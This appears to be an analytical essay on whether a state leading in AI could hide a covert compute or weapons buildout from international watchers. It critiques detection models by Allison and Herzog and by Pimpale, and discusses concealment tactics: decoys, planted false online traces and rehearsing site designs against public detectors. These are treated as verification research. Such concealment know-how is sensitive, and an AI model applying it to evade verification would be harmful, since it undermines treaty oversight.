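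The newest kind of deception is aimed at machines. In *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Gary Corn, a law professor and former military lawyer, describes systems that generate false radar, heat and sound signatures to fool an enemy's software. He asks who is responsible if the enemy then bombs civilians at the false location. He thinks it would be hard to hold the deceiver responsible merely for corrupting the enemy's decision. A similar problem could arise in peacetime if a leader's false clues pointed to an innocent company and a rival sabotaged it.

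### Limits that more data can't remove

Geist's book also argues that computers can't be relied on to lift the fog of war, however powerful they become. Herbert Lin of Stanford explains the argument and two limits to it in his review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025). According to Lin, Geist gives two reasons for his view.

First, data may be unreliable. To use it, an analyst needs a theory of which sources to ignore, and that theory has to come from outside the data. If the analyst uses more data to choose the theory, someone has to judge whether to trust that data too.

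This is a serious problem for a watcher that relies on a leader's own records, but less serious for one that can check one source against another. Satellite images exposed the false warship tracks of 2021 because whoever invented the tracks did not control the satellites. The watcher still had to trust the images, but trusting several unrelated satellite operators is a much weaker assumption than trusting the leader.

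The second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Every new sensor rules out some explanations of what is happening, but also gives the software more data to reconcile. For some problems, the work grows so fast that no realistic computer could keep up.

Tracking ships across radar images illustrates this. If three images each show the same 20 ships, there are about 6 × 10^36 ways to match the ships across all three. Known methods quickly find the best match between two images, but no known method is guaranteed to be quick in every case with three or more.

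Lin's first qualification is that these results describe the worst case. Most of the 6 × 10^36 combinations would require a tanker to cross an ocean in an hour, and software can discard them at once. If only such easy cases arise in practice, the theoretical limit may never matter. His second qualification is that an approximate answer may be good enough. For some problems, a fast method can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best one, but the guarantee fails if the designers made wrong assumptions about the problem. Neither qualification is completely reassuring, because a leader would try to create hard cases and break those assumptions.

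The difficulty of the computation seems to matter much less in detecting a buildout than in hunting missiles. An attacker has to find every launcher before any moves. A watcher looking for factories can let its computers run for a week, and it needs only a shortlist, not the single best explanation of all the data.

Lin agrees with Geist that a state under observation will adapt. It knows its own weapons better than the enemy does and can test countermeasures in simulations of the enemy's attack. When radar could detect bombers, air forces flew them lower and jammed the radar. Lin expects states to respond to each new way of finding missiles as well, with decoys and other measures.

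### A leader that uses its AI to search

A leader could also use its better AI to find what its rivals are hiding. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leader could then afford enough radar satellites and underwater drones that a trailing country could no longer hide its submarines and mobile missiles.

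His argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares what one side spends on a measure with what the other must spend to cancel it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, defence is too expensive to sustain. If AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival, without such AI, still pays $1 million per missile, the attacker has the unsustainable expense instead.

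Pimpale's tenfold saving looks optimistic. He uses the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly, where production takes 31% to 51% of spending and the rest goes on research, sales and administration. If AI did all of that other work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold saving would also require much cheaper production and parts. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper, citing a satellite's star tracker that sells for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

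The same ratio shows where AI would help a leader hide. In the earlier example, a decoy data centre cost about $21 million, while a sharp satellite image costs around $200. If AI made the decoy ten times cheaper and the watcher needed 100 images to rule it out, the leader would still spend about $105 for every dollar the watcher spent. For text, the ratio is reversed. A model can write a false job advertisement for less than a cent, while the search agent that Lermen and colleagues tested cost $1 to $4 per person it looked up. So better AI will probably help a leader plant false traces online much sooner than it helps build convincing decoy data centres.

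AI might also make it practical to build data centers in new places, such as under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a secret underwater site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips is technically possible. The main obstacle is that large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult under water. A leader whose AI could run robots well enough to do this maintenance would remove much of that obstacle. It would still have to build the site, and according to the paper, satellites would probably be a powerful way to detect construction, especially when combined with checks on suppliers. A finished underwater site would be much harder to find. Underground construction is easier to hide than underwater construction, but the finished site may be easier to find.

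Pimpale advises the trailing country to act early, by negotiating or by slowing the leader down, because nothing will work once the gap is large enough. He does not estimate the size of today's gap in the article.

### A model of the race

Allison and Herzog model this contest mathematically for secret nuclear weapons programmes. *P* measures how well technology helps a state build a bomb unseen, and *D* measures how well the rest of the world can detect it. *P* − *D* is positive when hiders are ahead.

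They assume that the two scores grow differently. Hiders benefit from commercial AI, which companies continually improve for their own reasons, so P follows a smooth *logistic* curve that rises faster and faster, then levels off near a ceiling. It levels off because even a brilliant design has to obey physics and somebody has to produce the material. D rises in occasional steps because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis.

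In the slowest of their scenarios, P starts at 20, has a ceiling of 120 and at first grows at a rate of 0.23 a year, which means doubling about every three years:

P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5 × e^(−0.23t))

D starts at 50, rises to 55 after three years and to 59 after seven. The two scores then give the chance that the world detects a secret programme:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

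The 0.1 is a floor, so there is always at least a 10% chance that something gives the hiders away, however good they get. The 0.4 sets how sharply the chance of detection falls as hiders pull ahead. When the scores are equal, that chance is 55%. An earlier formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make hiders easier to catch as they improved, but the version above fits the paper's results.

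Hiders overtake watchers when P reaches 55. This happens after 6.27 years, when e^(−0.23t) falls to about 0.236. The upgrade in year seven comes just too late, because it raises D only to 59 and P has reached 60 by then.

Allison and Herzog also assume that somewhere in the world a state starts a secret programme with a probability of 5% a year. For the 3.73 years that hiders are ahead in the first decade, about 90% of such attempts would go undetected. The expected number of undetected attempts is therefore roughly

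3.73 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.17

which matches the published figure. (A fuller calculation that follows the curve through the crossing gives about 0.16.) The probability of at least one undetected attempt in ten years is also about 16%.

They then suppose that governments invest heavily in detection. D rises to 62 after one year, 72 after three and 82 after six, and the slope increases to 0.6. The expected number of undetected attempts falls to 0.003.

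That number slightly overstates the benefit of the investment because the calculation stops at the end of year ten, when P has reached 80 and is only two points behind. If the curve continued and nobody improved detection again, hiders would overtake after about 10.3 years. Heavy investment delays this by about four years, which is a lot, but in Allison and Herzog's own calculation hiders never overtake.

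The faster scenarios are much worse for the watchers. In one, P doubles every 25 months, roughly the gap between two generations of OpenAI's models. In the other, it doubles every seven months, as some measures of AI ability have. Allison and Herzog also calculate what happens if more states try to build a bomb once hiding becomes easy, with up to four times as many attempts.

| Expected undetected attempts in ten years | P doubles every 3 years | Every 25 months | Every 7 months |
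|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary upgrades | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Heavy investment | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary upgrades, more states try | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Heavy investment, more states try | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

At the fastest rate, hiders overtake watchers after about 13 months with ordinary upgrades and 17 months with heavy investment. That four-month delay compares with four years for the same money in the slow scenario. When growth is steep, Allison and Herzog find that bringing an upgrade forward by two years helps more than doubling its size. At the fastest rate, they put more hope in export controls, limits on the spread of AI models, and giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

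### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody has measured any of these scores. Allison and Herzog say the model is meant to organise thinking and can't predict anything, and they use scenarios because the data for a forecast doesn't exist.

The result depends heavily on the starting scores. With D 30 points ahead of P and a slope of 0.4, the odds of catching a secret programme today are more than 100,000 to 1, which is hard to believe given how long Iraq hid its calutrons. Allison and Herzog say they chose the slope to match the 90% chance of detection that nuclear inspectors aim for, but at that slope a lead of about five points would give that chance. If D started only five points ahead, hiders would overtake watchers in little more than a year, even in the slowest scenario.

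The paper also contradicts itself about the floor. It says that raising the floor from 10% to 15% would halve the number of undetected attempts in the fastest scenarios. Its own formula gives a drop of about 6%, because 85% of late attempts would escape instead of 90%.

The figure of 5% a year for new attempts comes partly from counting programmes that somebody discovered, which leaves out any that nobody did.

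The model's outcome depends mostly on the assumption that AI improves hiding smoothly and detection only in jumps. If D followed the same kind of curve as P, with the same growth rate and ceiling but its higher starting point, hiders would never overtake watchers. So the model is best read as a warning about watchers that are slow to use new tools. It provides very little evidence about whether AI is inherently better for hiding.

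Detection of a buildout could improve more steadily than detection of a bomb programme, because companies already develop better models and satellites for paying customers. Epoch AI can start using a new language model on the day it comes out, whereas nuclear inspectors need agreement from member states before they can install a camera.

### What a lead of a few months would be worth

Allison and Herzog compare hiders with watchers in general and don't consider the case where one state's AI is ahead of another's. Their formulas can be adapted to that case, but the result is only an illustration and doesn't come from their paper.

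A leader that is four months ahead has the hiding ability today that others will have in four months. How many points that is worth depends on how fast P is growing. Growth is fastest halfway to the ceiling, where P rises by a quarter of the ceiling times the growth rate each year:

- At a growth rate of 0.23, that is 6.9 points a year, or 2.3 points in four months.
- At 1.19, the rate for a doubling every seven months, it is 35.7 points a year, or 11.9 in four months.

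Without the 10% floor, each extra point divides the odds of detection by e^0.4, or about 1.5. The lead therefore cuts the odds by a factor of about 2.5 in the slow case and about 117 in the fast case. If the chance of detection was 50% without the lead, it falls to 28% in the slow case and to under 1% in the fast case. With the floor, it falls from 55% to 36% in the slow case and to 11% in the fast case.

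The slope matters as much as the growth rate. Allison and Herzog tested slopes from 0.25 to 0.6 and found little effect on their ten-year totals, because hiders spend most of the decade well behind or well ahead. But the slope has a very large effect on how much a lead helps when the sides are close.

| Slope | Odds cut by a four-month lead, slow growth | Odds cut by a four-month lead, fast growth |
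|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 20 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 117 times |
| 0.6 | 4 times | 1,260 times |

A range from 1.8 to 1,260 is too wide to guide any decision, but it suggests that the same four months could hinder the watcher slightly or leave it almost unable to detect anything, depending on how quickly AI improves the methods of hiding. A benchmark that doubles every seven months doesn't measure that speed, because getting better at writing software doesn't make a factory correspondingly harder to see.

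The advantage would also be temporary. In the fast case, P grows fastest after about 16 months. By year five it is so close to its ceiling that a four-month lead makes a difference of only about half a point.

Real leads seem to be roughly this size. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. These averages come from public tests, and both countries have released stronger models since. They also leave out models that companies haven't released. A leader preparing a covert buildout would have good reason to keep its best model private, so its real lead could be larger than any published estimate.

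### Whether good-enough AI suffices

A watcher may not need the best AI if a weaker one can read the available data about as well as anything could. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes AI as spreading widely and finding new uses in intelligence, so a watcher with weaker AI should at least have serviceable tools.

Better AI can improve the analysis of satellite images only so far, because no model can recover detail that the satellite never recorded. Suppose a decent detector finds 90% of large new sites in free images and a perfect one would find 93%. Having weaker AI would then lose the watcher only three percentage points, and it would gain far more from sharper images, which it can buy. Weaker AI is a bigger disadvantage in reading text, where a stronger model may find a connection between two documents that a weaker one misses.

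The leader also has to hide from many watchers at once. If 20 groups each have a 10% chance per year of finding a hidden site, and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Halving each group's chance to 5% would still leave a combined chance of 64%. To get the combined chance below 20%, the leader would have to cut each group's chance to about 1%. But assuming independence probably overstates the combined chance. If all 20 groups run the same free model on the same free images, they will tend to miss the same sites, and the combined chance could be much closer to 10% than to 88%.

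Finding one hidden site may be enough to change a rival's plans. It also gives other watchers an example of what to look for, as the first Chinese silo field did for those who found the second. A leader can reduce this risk by making each site different, but then it loses the savings of building 20 sites to one design.

Insiders can also expose a site. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest whistleblower programmes that reward people for revealing hidden data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that spreading the work over very many small clusters would probably require many accomplices. Better AI doesn't obviously make accomplices more loyal, but it may let the leader manage with fewer of them.

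The watcher's AI also improves while the leader builds. The first building at Huawei's Horinger campus took 20 months. If the watcher's AI is seven months behind the leader's, then by the time such a building opens, the watcher will have AI as good as the leader had 13 months into construction. The watcher can run that newer AI on all the old images, which the leader can no longer change. This argument fails if the gap widens sharply during construction, or if AI makes construction much faster.

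The leader's strongest advantage is that it can check how its plans would look to watchers before construction starts, because watchers often use public models and free images that the leader can also get. If each design has a 5% chance of escaping a particular detector, and the leader tests 100 independent designs on a computer, the chance that at least one escapes is over 99%. The leader can then build a design that escaped, and the watcher never sees the ones that failed.

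Rehearsal is less reliable against a watcher that keeps part of its method secret. A government can train its own detector, use classified images and not say which places a person will check. A research group usually publishes its methods so that others can trust its results, which helps the leader. The group could publish how its detector works in general and keep the trained version and its threshold secret, though others might then trust its results somewhat less. A site that escapes every software detector may still look odd to an analyst, as most of the measured attacks on image models would.

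Slow institutions may be a bigger handicap than weak models. Allison and Herzog describe promising detection software that may sit unused for years because of worries about sovereignty, commercial secrecy and testing. If an agency's country is seven months behind in AI and the agency takes two years to approve a tool, it is 31 months behind in practice. A small company using a free model that is three months behind could be far ahead of that agency, though it would have fewer sensors and no power to act on what it found.

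Leaders also depend on institutions, which may be slow to adopt AI. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, whom Allison and Herzog cite, argues that states may struggle to bring new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did in the past. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so common that most states already have people who can use it, much as Ukraine's drone racers became the core of its military drone operations. Their reply seems right for writing software or planning purchases. But a construction ministry will probably adapt much more slowly, because it has to change how thousands of contractors pour concrete, deliver transformers and dump rock, and satellites can photograph those activities.
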